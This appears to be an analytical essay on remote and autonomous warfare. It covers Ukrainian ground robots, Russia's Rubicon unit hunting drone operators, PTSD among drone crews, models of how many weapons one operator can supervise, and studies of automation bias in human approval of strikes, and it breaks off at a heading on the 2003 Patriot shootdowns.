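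The claim comes from the commander of the robot company, who uses the call sign Makar. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun* takes it from his interview with DevDroid, the robot's manufacturer. *Our terminator* (2025), from the Ukrainian military news outlet ArmyInform, repeats it based on a video from the 3rd Army Corps, to which his company belongs, and adds that the operators sat in a secure shelter and that nobody on their side died. A spokesperson for the corps later told Washington Technology that the operator was about 10 kilometres away. Drones watched the crossroads, and the operator opened fire once they had confirmed a threat.

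The robot held its position for 45 days, but not continuously. According to Defence Leaders' *Ukrainian Combat Robot Holds Frontline Position for Six Weeks*, it drove forward each day and withdrew to a covered spot each evening. Charter 97's *The AFU Combat Robot Held Its Own Position For 45 Days* (2026), a summary of Makar's interview with Business Insider, adds that a crew about 4 kilometres from the line of contact serviced the robot every two days. Servicing took around four hours at first, and two after the unit bought more batteries.

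The date is also uncertain. The corps spokesperson said the operation took place in the summer of 2025, but Charter 97 reports that Makar's company wasn't formed until that September. The same soldiers may have run the robot before they became a company, or one of the dates may be wrong.

Every account comes from the unit, its corps or the manufacturer, all of which gain from the publicity. Makar's company was raising money from the public at the time of the Business Insider interview. None of the accounts gives the number or size of the Russian attacks. Still, it is quite believable that one robot, with drones watching over it, did the daytime work of an infantry post and so kept several soldiers away from that crossroads. That matters a great deal because evacuating a wounded soldier in this war takes 24 to 72 hours, according to The Cipher Brief.

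Andriy Biletskyi, who commands the same corps, expects much larger savings in manpower. According to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he argues that units with many ground robots could need up to 30 per cent fewer front-line infantry by the end of 2026, and eventually up to 80 per cent fewer. These figures are an advocate's forecast, and the example of one crossroads is weak evidence for them.

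Ukraine also hopes to move the operators away from the front. The Cipher Brief quotes the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, as saying that Ukraine "needs to remove UAV operators from the battlefield", and reports that the near-term goal is to let them fly drones from anywhere in the country. A relay near the front could pass video and commands over the internet or a satellite. The extra delay would make manual flying harder, but last-stage guidance would partly make up for the delay.

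Even if the pilot moves farther away, a drone with a range of 15 kilometres still has to take off within 15 kilometres of its target, and someone has to bring it there, connect the battery and attach the charge. Ground robots or automatic launch boxes may one day do this. Until then, the plan would protect the pilot, but the engineer and the driver would still have to work within that range.

### How Rubicon hunts drone operators

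Russia's defence minister set up Rubicon in August 2024. Its detachments target Ukrainian drone teams and supply routes well behind the front line, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. A drone team can reveal its position whenever it sends a radio command to its drone, because enemy receivers can pick up the signal. The institute says a Rubicon detachment includes radar teams, electronic warfare teams and teams that search for radio signals. Once these teams have found an antenna or a launch site, attack drones can strike the people beside it.

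One Ukrainian brigade lost up to 70 per cent of its drone operators in a week, according to Rob Lee, a military analyst at the Foreign Policy Research Institute who often travels to the Ukrainian front. Lee got the figure from the brigade. The earliest account is in RFE/RL's *Inside Rubicon, The Elite Russian Drone Unit Wreaking Havoc On Ukraine's Troops*, from September 2025. The Cipher Brief repeats the figure, but neither article names the brigade.

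Lee is a good source, but the figure is hard to interpret. The article does not say how many operators the brigade had in that sector, so 70 per cent could mean 14 people out of 20 or 140 out of 200. Nor does it say whether "losing" them includes the lightly wounded. "Up to" also makes the figure an upper limit, and a brigade is more likely to mention its worst week than an ordinary one. The figure is therefore evidence of what Rubicon can do in a brigade's bad week, and cannot be used as a casualty rate for Ukrainian operators.

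Other reports make it more plausible. The commander of a battalion in Ukraine's 93rd Brigade told CNN in August 2025 that his unit had lost most of its vehicles, launch sites, antennas and communications equipment within a week of Rubicon's arrival. These are losses of equipment, but people work beside launch sites and antennas. RFE/RL also cites a count by LostArmour, a pro-Kremlin website that tracks strikes, in which just over a quarter of Rubicon's strikes hit drones and another 15 per cent hit radars, communications and electronic warfare systems. Rubicon evidently puts much of its effort into hitting the machines as well as their operators.

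The operators are harder to replace, as one of them says in Semafor's *Russian unit targets Ukraine drone pilots* (2025). This explains why Russia has invested so much in hunting them. Rubicon, the Russian unit that does so, grew from about 1,450 people in early 2025 to about 5,000 in spring 2026, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute, although it lowered its recruitment standards to get there.

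Remote operation protects soldiers more the farther they are from the enemy and the harder they are to find. The Taliban could not reach a Reaper crew in Nevada. A Ukrainian pilot 5 kilometres behind the front is probably still safer than the infantry ahead of him, but he has become a priority target. American commanders no longer expect the safety they had in Afghanistan. General Dan Caine, the most senior US officer, said in September 2026 that his forces must assume that autonomous systems will hunt them (Harper, 2026, *Joint Chiefs chairman says U.S. forces must prepare to be ‘hunted’*).

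### Post-traumatic stress among drone crews

Operators who are physically safe still see people die, and often help to kill them. Psychologists have mostly looked for post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), in which a person keeps reliving a terrible event, avoids reminders of it and stays constantly on edge.

Chappelle and colleagues surveyed 1,084 US Air Force operators of Predators and Reapers. Using the PCL-M, a checklist of 17 symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder, the operators rated from 1 to 5 how much each symptom had bothered them over the past month. A possible case had to include at least one symptom of reliving a traumatic event, three of avoidance and two of being on edge, all rated moderate or worse. Forty-seven operators, or 4.3 per cent, met these criteria. Chappelle and colleagues compare this with rates of 10 to 18 per cent among troops returning from deployment, and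 with less than 1 per cent in the medical records of drone operators.

The 4.3 per cent figure could be too high or too low. Only 49 per cent of the operators invited took part, and those with the worst symptoms may have been more or less willing to answer than the rest. A checklist also cannot replace a clinician's diagnosis. But the gap between the survey and the medical records suggests that some operators do not take their symptoms to a military doctor. Operators who had spent more than two years in the post or worked more than 50 hours a week were more likely to meet the criteria, though these factors explained only about 3 per cent of the variation.

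*Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), a later Air Force survey, examined which experiences are linked to PTSD. It gave the PCL-5, a newer version of the checklist, to 715 drone personnel who had witnessed at least one traumatic event in real time. This time 6.15 per cent met the criteria. The increase does not show that crews were getting worse, because the sample left out everyone who had seen nothing traumatic. The risk rose with the number of times that people had watched the enemy kill civilians, or had felt partly responsible for a bystander's injury or death.

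Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, used medical records to follow 678,548 enlisted soldiers through 2012–14, of whom 2,856 had worked as drone operators. Doctors diagnosed PTSD in 3.26 per cent of the operators and 6.87 per cent of the others. The operators were younger and a smaller share of them had been in combat, which explains part of the gap. After adjustment for such differences, the operators' risk of a diagnosis was still 34 per cent lower.

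The Army result is reassuring, but operators were also less likely to be screened for PTSD, so some cases may have gone undiagnosed. Among the soldiers who were screened, operators scored about the same as everyone else after adjustment. The Army group also includes people who flew unarmed reconnaissance drones, so the result is weak evidence about those who fire missiles.

The smaller studies report different results. *The contribution of personal and seniority variables* (Gal, Shelef and colleagues, 2016) found that 41 Israeli operators had average depression and anxiety scores well below the level for a diagnosis. Tennies (2019), in a US Air Force journal, writes that almost a quarter of intelligence analysts have mental health injuries from supporting remote operations. This figure suggests that people who only watch and never fire can suffer too. It does not contradict the surveys of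 pilots, because mental health injuries include much more than PTSD.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable PTSD rate for Ukraine. Between March and May 2026, Skorokhod and colleagues interviewed 39 veterans who had left the forces within the previous two years, including 32 who had carried out strikes. Veteran Hub reports that most of the veterans did not experience striking the enemy as traumatic. They found it harder to watch over an assault group in trouble when they had no means of attacking, and felt helpless. Many described poor sleep and eye strain, but their return to civilian life depended more on their overall combat experience than on having flown drones.

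Interviews with thirty-nine volunteers cannot show what share of operators are troubled, and the sample excludes anyone still serving or unwilling to talk. The interviews are more useful for showing what troubles operators. The Kyiv Post's champion pilots, who said they slept well, are even less representative than these volunteers.

### Does distance make killing easier?

One view is that remote operation distances the soldier from the victim, because a person on a screen comes to seem like a figure in a video game. Nelson and colleagues mention this theory as a possible reason for lower rates of PTSD. The opposite view is that the camera brings the operator closer to the victim than most soldiers have ever been. Unlike a bomber crew that never sees its victims, a Reaper crew may remember following a man for days, seeing him eat with his family, killing him, and then staying overhead to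 count the dead.

In the Ukrainian interviews, some veterans told Veteran Hub that physical distance made strikes easier to bear, and some had coped by treating combat as a game or by dehumanising the enemy. But the researchers regard these as defences against a reality that the operators fully understood. A 39-year-old veteran said that flying felt physical, as though he had wings instead of legs. Some veterans also showed signs of moral injury, the lasting distress that follows when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs.

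Studies from outside Ukraine have linked long surveillance to empathy with the enemy. They have also linked moral injury to killing from safety and then going home that evening. Skorokhod and colleagues doubt that these findings apply to Ukraine, where operators are near the front and are defending their own country. The type of drone probably matters too. A first-person-view pilot may see the target for less than a minute, and the video cuts out on impact.

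Distance alone therefore seems to explain little. Most of the Ukrainian veterans could accept killing an enemy soldier because they believed it saved their comrades. Operators in both countries were troubled by harm to people they wanted to protect, whether bystanders in the American survey or Ukrainian infantry in the interviews. Last-stage guidance could make this distress worse, since an operator may have to watch a drone close in on bystanders when it can no longer be stopped. The American data cannot show whether it does, because they predate the spread of such guidance.

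Checklists for PTSD also miss some moral injury, because people can feel guilt and shame without having flashbacks or being constantly alert. The US defence act for fiscal 2026 requires a study of PTSD, moral injury, depression, anxiety and burnout among drone crews and the intelligence staff who support them, according to SOAA's *Mental Health in the Age of Remote Warfare*.

### The medal that nobody received

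In February 2013 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, created the Distinguished Warfare Medal for exceptional acts that directly affected combat, wherever the person was. He had drone and cyber operators in mind. The medal ranked above the Bronze Star and above the Purple Heart, which goes to soldiers wounded or killed by the enemy.

Veterans' groups and many members of Congress objected that a medal for someone in no physical danger should not outrank one for a soldier who had been under fire, though few denied that operators deserved recognition. Panetta's successor, Chuck Hagel, ordered a review in March and cancelled the medal in April, before anyone had received it. In 2016 the Pentagon introduced a small letter "R", for "remote", that operators could wear on existing medals.

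The dispute was about honour, since the law was already clear. A drone pilot in the armed forces is a combatant, so an enemy at war with the United States may lawfully attack her at her base in Nevada, just as it may attack a rifleman in a trench. Panetta's medal recognised the effect of a soldier's actions, whereas his critics thought the highest honours should go to those who risk their lives. Both are reasonable things to honour, but remote operation lets a pilot save a platoon without risking her life in the process.

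How an army classifies operators also affects their medical care. US military clinics routinely screen troops for PTSD when they return from a deployment. Chappelle and colleagues point out that drone crews have no such return, because they fight from their home base for years at a stretch. If the services count only physical danger as combat, they can easily overlook operators who have watched hundreds of hours of fighting.

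The critics' argument is much weaker in Ukraine, where a pilot in a dugout may be Rubicon's top target. It would become stronger again if Fedorov's plan succeeded, because some pilots would then fly from offices in Lviv while others flew from cellars near the front. The army would have to decide whether to award both groups the same medal for the same strike.

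## How many weapons can one person control?

The number depends on what the person has to do. A pilot who steers a first-person-view drone by hand can fly only one at a time, and in Ukraine each mission usually takes several people. Someone who only tells machines where to go can manage dozens, and in an American trial one commander sent out about a hundred, some of them simulated. But someone who has to look at every target before a weapon attacks can probably keep up with only two or three weapons if the weapons find targets often.

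### From steering to supervisory control

With supervisory control, an operator can tell a drone to search a stretch of road and turn to something else until it reports a vehicle. The classic early description is in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. Its scale of automation has ten levels, which also fit armed drones:

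| Level | Who does what | If the task is attacking a target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person makes every decision and the computer only carries it out | Human in the loop |
| 2–4 | The computer lists options, recommends one or selects one, and the person decides whether to act on it | Human in the loop |
| 5 | The computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Human in the loop |
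| 6 | The computer selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it | Human on the loop |
| 7–10 | The computer acts without asking. It always reports afterwards at level 7, only on request at level 8, and only when its own rules call for it at levels 9 and 10. At level 10 it also determines whether to act at all | Human out of the loop |

A drone can be at level 7 for navigation and level 5 for attacks. Raising the navigation level lets one person run more drones without giving up any decision about whom to attack.

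Supervising can also leave a person with too little to do. The National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) describes automation creating jobs with "very high levels of responsibility and very little to do". Giving the operator more machines is an obvious remedy, but at some point she will have too many to supervise.

### The fan-out formula

Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. In *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, Olsen and Goodrich calculate it from how long a robot can go without attention. Their example is a simple robot that drives in the direction the user sets until it reaches a tree or a rock, then stops and waits.

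The neglect time, NT, is how long the robot keeps working acceptably by itself. The interaction time, IT, is how long the person needs to get it going again. One robot therefore takes up a fraction IT/(NT + IT) of the person's time, and the fan-out, FO, is 1 divided by that fraction:

FO = (NT + IT)/IT = NT/IT + 1

Suppose a drone can search alone for 90 seconds (its neglect time) and then needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention. It takes up a quarter of her time, so she can run 90/30 + 1 = 4 drones (her fan-out). While she deals with one, the other three carry on searching. A drone she flies by hand has a neglect time close to zero, which gives a fan-out of 1.

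This calculation assumes that the drones never need her at the same moment and that she notices at once when one does. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, therefore add the time a drone spends waiting for attention, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

If each drone waits 15 seconds, the operator can control 90/(30 + 15) + 1 = 3 drones instead of 4.

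Both versions give an upper limit rather than a prediction. They treat the machines as identical, but real fleets may be mixed. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a simulation in which one operator supervises aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles together.

The formula's inputs are also less reliable than they look. Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen the neglect time by making the robot slower, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. Users who distrust a robot step in sooner, which shortens the neglect time. Interaction time tends to grow with the number of robots, because the person has to remember what each one was doing. Interaction time is also hard to measure, since nobody can see when an operator is thinking about a particular robot. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood instead measure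 the fan-out and the robots' activity time, then use the formula to calculate interaction effort.

### What keeps the drones waiting?

Cummings and Mitchell tested their version on 12 people, most of them officers or officer cadets. Each supervised four simulated armed drones on a mission against enemy air defences. The drones flew planned routes on their own. The operator changed the plans when something unexpected happened and answered questions from a simulated superior.

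Three people used each of four versions of the software. One showed the schedule as a table of text, and another showed it as a coloured timeline. A third added warnings of busy periods and recommendations for avoiding them. The most automated version armed and fired the weapons by itself unless the operator stopped it within 30 seconds, which put her on the loop rather than in it.

Most of the waiting happened because operators had not noticed that a drone needed them. These waits averaged 264 seconds, while waits for an operator busy with another drone averaged 35 seconds. Including both kinds of wait in the formula lowered the predicted capacity by 36 per cent with the most automated version of the software and by up to 67 per cent with the others.

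The software version that gave recommendations did worst under heavy workload. Its users kept trying to perfect the schedule and lost track of the drones, so computer help can take up attention as well as save it. Only three people used each version, so the exact percentages mean little. But unnoticed problems plausibly cause much of the difficulty, and the basic formula leaves them out.

### Why approving attacks is a tighter limit

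Now suppose that the weapons fly themselves perfectly and the operator only reviews targets. On average, each weapon sends her a target every two minutes, and she takes 30 seconds to review it. This is the same workload as in the first fan-out example, where each drone needed 30 seconds in every 120. But the targets now arrive at random, and the review times vary randomly too.

Mathematicians call this an M/M/1 queue, the simplest model of random arrivals at a single counter. The average time from alert to decision is

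time = 1/(review rate − alert rate)

The operator can review two targets a minute, and each weapon adds half an alert a minute. With two weapons, the average time from an alert to the end of its review is 1/(2 − 1) = 1 minute. With three, it is 1/(2 − 1.5) = 2 minutes. With four, alerts arrive as fast as she can review them, and because they arrive unevenly, the queue grows without limit. The last column shows how far a truck at 54 kilometres an hour travels in that time.

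| Weapons | Share of her time spent reviewing | Average time from alert to decision | Distance the truck travels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 40 seconds | 600 metres |
| 2 | 50% | 1 minute | 900 metres |
| 3 | 75% | 2 minutes | 1.8 kilometres |
| 4 | 100% | Grows without limit | – |

For this workload, the fan-out formula gives a limit of four weapons, but the queueing model gives a limit of three. Even three may be too many, because the operator would be busy 75 per cent of the time. Cummings and Mitchell cite earlier studies in which operators did significantly worse once they were busy more than 70 per cent of the time. Some decisions would also take much longer than the average, with about one in twelve taking more than five minutes.

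The limit depends heavily on how often the weapons find possible targets. If each weapon finds one every 20 minutes instead of every two minutes, the same operator can review the targets of 20 weapons with an average of one minute from alert to decision. False alarms also take up her time, because she has to look at a tractor before she can reject it. In a real battle, the alerts would probably bunch together, as when a convoy comes into view of several drones at once, which would make the delays longer than in the model.

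The model also assumes that a weapon keeps searching and sending alerts while its earlier alerts wait for an answer. If each weapon instead circles over its first target until the operator answers, the queue can never be longer than the number of weapons, but more and more of them spend their time circling.

Better software reduces the work of steering but may increase the work of reviewing targets. A drone that avoids obstacles by itself needs its operator less often, but one that recognises vehicles from farther away may send her more targets to review. Delays also matter more in reviewing than in steering. A drone that needs a new route can usually circle for a minute, but in that time a truck awaiting review may reach a village.

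An operator with too many alerts can shorten her reviews. With four weapons, cutting the average review from 30 seconds to 20 brings the time from alert to decision back to one minute. With 100 weapons, she would have to spend less than 1.2 seconds on each target to stop the queue from growing. Reviews that short leave little time for independent checking, which makes automation bias more likely.

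### One commander and a hundred robots

The best-known evidence that one person can supervise a large swarm comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its last field exercise took place in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, an Army base, so the results are almost five years old. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) answers its question with a plain yes.

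The swarm consisted of small ground robots and drones, most of them quadcopters. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the town as a three-dimensional model with a symbol for each vehicle. The commander chose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and the software could pick suitable vehicles nearby. The vehicles then planned their own routes. In engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), Adams compares this to a quarterback choosing a play.

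The figure of 100 needs some qualification. On the day important visitors came to watch, the team had 91 real vehicles, and one commander sent out 74 of them in the first 35 minutes. The total for the shift reached 103 after the team added 30 simulated vehicles. In the final shift the team had 140 real vehicles and 50 simulated ones, but two commanders shared the work and sent out 110 vehicles between them. These totals include every vehicle that set off at some point, and fewer were active at any one time.

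To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned the readings into an estimate of overall workload. An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from twelve shifts, 377 reached that threshold, which is about 3.1 per cent, though Adams and colleagues report 3.2.

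The overload came in bursts. During the visitors' 35 minutes, 16 per cent of the estimates were over the threshold. The longest burst lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, on a day when the radio network kept failing. Overload lasting several minutes would matter a great deal if the operator had to approve attacks during that time.

The estimates are rough. Only two people served as commander, and both had helped develop the system, so they knew it far better than an ordinary soldier would. Their headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers took the visual workload from a model of someone supervising a single aircraft. The noise meter kept failing, and stress seems to have inflated the estimates of physical workload.

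One commander felt "red lined" when he could not rely on the software to choose vehicles and had to pick them himself. When the position data fell half a minute or more behind, he felt the team was "flying blind". These problems came from the software and the network, and the commander had to make up for both.

The count of "one person" also includes only the person in the headset, not the people who changed batteries, watched for accidents and relayed messages. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account of work under OFFSET, describes a human team with five roles. The swarm commander planned the mission, and a separate swarm operator turned the plan into instructions for the vehicles.

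### Supervising movement is not reviewing attacks

The OFFSET commanders did not have to judge from video whether someone was a fighter or a civilian. DARPA had put up printed square codes around the town to stand for fighters, civilians, bombs and other things. A vehicle's camera read each code, and the software looked up what it meant. To "neutralise" an enemy, a vehicle only had to come close enough to exchange a Bluetooth signal with a device.

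The team had tried live video in earlier exercises and found it little use outdoors, because the pictures were poor, bandwidth was short and vehicles often lost contact. Indoors the vehicles had no link at all. Adams and colleagues expect that even a few video feeds would add to the commander's workload, and that error-prone recognition software might too. An armed swarm with a human in the loop would probably need both. The experiment is therefore good evidence that one person can direct the movement of many robots, but it did not test whether that person could also check their targets.

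One person can command many robots to move much more easily than they can check many targets. In *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* (2022), also from OFFSET, the user shows on a touchscreen how the swarm should spread out, and each robot works out its own part. The gesture is the same for ten robots as for a hundred. But the operator has to look at a hundred separate targets one at a time, unless they approve them as a group.

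A more recent experiment, *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026), tested only monitoring. Thirty-four volunteers watched seven-second clips of between 4 and 24 simulated drones. One drone disappeared partway through, and the volunteers had to say what colour it had been. Adding two drones from one clip to the next made little difference to accuracy, but adding eight made people less accurate than when the number stayed the same. After a small drop in numbers, people felt some relief, but they still tended to rate their workload at least as high as when they had seen the smaller number twice in a row.

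This matters for armed swarms because they shrink when a drone explodes or crashes and grow when reinforcements arrive. But the volunteers only watched coloured shapes and made no decisions about attacks. Hunt and colleagues expect software to do most of this monitoring in practice, leaving people to assign tasks and handle new problems.

In combat, one person has often controlled far fewer drones. Zelenskyy said that Operation Spiderweb used 117 drones and 117 operators. In 2025, Ukrainian units using software from the company Swarmer were reportedly sending out drones in groups of about three, with a person still authorising the strikes. The Ghost Bat test involved only one target, so we can learn little from it about how an operator would cope with several at once. Ukraine can reportedly send hundreds of Hornets to one area, but a small crew could hardly review all their targets if the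 Hornets found them at a rate close to the one in the example.

### What can an army do when there are too many targets to review?

The army can add reviewers. Two people who share the alerts from four weapons take an average of 40 seconds to decide on each one. If each handled two of the weapons alone, the average would be a minute. Sharing is faster because whoever is free takes the next target, but both people then have to understand what all four weapons are doing. The army still needs one person for every two weapons, so it saves much less manpower than the phrase "one person, many drones" suggests. If operators need a commander's permission, the commander can become the bottleneck instead.

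An operator can also approve targets in groups. One decision can cover a convoy of ten trucks, so the operator does one review instead of ten. This works well if the trucks stay together on a road that only the military uses. If they scatter, or a bus has joined the convoy, the operator has approved a group without checking everything in it.

An army could also let the weapons attack after a countdown, as in the most automated version of Cummings and Mitchell's software. Weapons would no longer queue for a decision, because the operator's silence would count as consent. In the three-weapon example, about 78 per cent of decisions take longer than 30 seconds, so a 30-second countdown would usually end before the operator had decided, if she worked through the alerts in order at the same pace.

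*War Elephants* (Feldman, Dant and Dreany, 2024) proposes that specialist operators watch for patterns in how the weapons behave, much as elephant drivers in ancient armies watched their animals. It recommends detecting when a swarm's behaviour is deteriorating and withdrawing the affected weapons. One author works at the US Marine Corps Warfighting Lab, but the paper relies on historical analogies and does not test the proposal. The approach could suit a swarm too large for anyone to review target by target, because one person can follow a pattern across many drones. But the operator would no longer be in the loop for each attack, and a swarm that mistook tractors for military trucks might hit several before anyone saw the pattern.

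## Does human approval catch the machine's mistakes?

Human reviewers catch some of the machine's mistakes, and they catch more when they have time to look and information that the software lacks. The evidence is mixed. In one experiment, military cadets followed an AI's wrong advice about one time in twelve. In another, civilians changed their decisions most of the time when a robot objected at random.

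Governments often present human approval as the main safeguard. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, told senators in spring 2026 that "humans make decisions" and that "AI is not making lethal decisions" (Lyngaas, 2026, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). He was talking about software that recommends targets to headquarters, but an army could say the same about a drone whose operator approves each attack. The strength of this safeguard depends on how many wrong targets the humans reject.

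### How much can a reviewer improve the machine's accuracy?

Suppose a drone's software scans 1,000 objects, of which 50 are lawful targets. It finds 90 per cent of the lawful targets, which is 45, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 950 objects, which is about 48. Because the other objects far outnumber the lawful targets, even a 5 per cent error rate produces more false alerts than correct ones. If the drone attacked everything the software flagged, 49 per cent of its attacks would be on lawful targets.

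Now add an operator who has to approve each attack. The table gives the average results for different operators.

| Operator | Attacks on lawful targets | Attacks on anything else | Share of attacks on lawful targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 47.5 | 49% |
| Passes 90% of right alerts, stops 80% of wrong ones | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81% |
| Passes 90% of right alerts, stops 20% of wrong ones | 40.5 | 38 | 52% |
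| Rejects half of all alerts at random | 22.5 | 23.75 | 49% |

An operator who stops 80 per cent of the wrong alerts prevents 38 wrong attacks, and one who stops 20 per cent prevents nine or ten. Both count as a human in the loop and both reject some alerts, so an outsider could easily mistake one for the other. An operator who rejects alerts at random also prevents many wrong attacks, but only because she attacks less often, and the attacks she approves are no more accurate than the software's alerts.

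None of these operators can correct the software's failure to detect five lawful targets, because they see only the objects it flags. Accuracy also depends on how rare lawful targets are. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects were lawful targets, as might happen in a town, the same software would produce nine right alerts and about 50 wrong ones. Even the operator who stops 80 per cent of the wrong alerts would then approve more wrong attacks than right ones.

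### Automation bias and its opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on a wrong output, as when an operator approves a strike on a tractor because the software labelled it a military truck. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alert. For example, an operator who watches only what the software has marked on her screen may overlook an unmarked child.

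The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's output even when there is good reason to think it is right. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. But the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had recorded the aircraft climbing while crew members reported it descending, so they may have misread the machine rather than distrusted it.

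An operator with automation bias approves attacks that the machine wrongly recommends, while one with algorithm aversion lets lawful targets go or attacks despite correct information from the machine, as happened on the Vincennes.

### How often do people follow bad advice?

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the most alarming results, from two simulated drone-strike experiments, one with 135 people in a laboratory and one with 423 people online. The researchers first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight pictures for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its answer, participants answered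 again, and then they chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot's answers were random, though participants did not know this. When it disagreed with them, they reversed their answer 58 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67 per cent of the time online. In the laboratory, people got 72 per cent of their first answers right, but only 54 per cent of their final answers when the robot had disagreed. Online, accuracy fell from 65 to 41 per cent. The robot's human-like manner made little difference, since a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box changed people's minds 65 per cent of the time.

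The participants weren't soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military target identification. Participants also couldn't check the robot's opinion against anything but a brief memory, because the symbol was gone. In the online experiment, they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. It makes sense to listen to an adviser who seems more competent, but they were wrong to assume without evidence that the robot was competent, even though it had told them it could be wrong. The experiment is probably a better guide to an operator who has glimpsed a blurry shape than to one with a clear picture and several minutes.

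But people can also follow bad advice when they can see the evidence for themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions they thought came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 per cent among very experienced ones. Reading mammograms is very different from reviewing alerts on a battlefield, but the experiment suggests that a reviewer who stops only 20 per cent of wrong alerts is quite realistic, even among trained professionals.

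*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied a much larger group, 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

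In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answer after receiving advice 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, Horowitz and Kahn estimate that the rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 per cent among those with the most. They attribute this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The differences are modest, however, and because switching includes taking good advice as well as bad, they are better evidence of who listens to an AI than of who makes mistakes because of it.

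### Are soldiers any better?

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the nine-country survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

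This result is encouraging, but military training may not explain it. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, while the civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than chance, so many of the civilians may have been guessing or not trying. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores, but this cannot fully separate the effect of training from those of ability and effort. The cadets also earned a little course credit for taking part, and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar. They were students at a computer, with no experience of making such decisions in combat.

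Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion is much more common than automation bias. That figure is hard to believe. For cadets it is 229 out of 516 trials, but only about half of the trials, roughly 258, should have contained correct advice. To reject it 229 times, the cadets would have had to start with a wrong answer in nearly nine out of ten of those trials, although they did well in practice. The count probably includes cadets who were right from the start and kept their answer when the AI agreed. The study is therefore useful evidence on automation bias but weak evidence on aversion.

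A much larger study, *Black Box Warfare* (2026) in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested 2,015 serving Israeli military personnel on a task closer to their real work. Its two experiments used a replica of an AI system for military targeting. According to the abstract, which Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces, the researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, especially when a strike was likely to cause high collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion.

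This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers automatically approve whatever a machine proposes. But soldiers can be reluctant to approve without being able to spot mistakes. For example, an operator could reject half of all alerts at random. People who know researchers are studying them may also be more careful than a tired officer with a long list of targets.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026), participants chose whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with or without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels had no significant effect in either direction. The scenes were fairly simple, and people felt confident in what they saw. The result fits Holbrook and colleagues' finding that people who were surer of their first answer were less likely to change it when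 the robot disagreed. Labels may have the most influence when the picture is poor, which is also when the software is most likely to be wrong.

People also seem to distrust machines more on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in military decisions, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant mentioned following the AI's advice blindly, but this is weak evidence that none did, because people rarely notice or admit it. Someone can also doubt a computer's opinion on how many deaths are acceptable and still believe it when it labels a vehicle as a military truck. An operator who approves a drone strike relies mostly on such labels.

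### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

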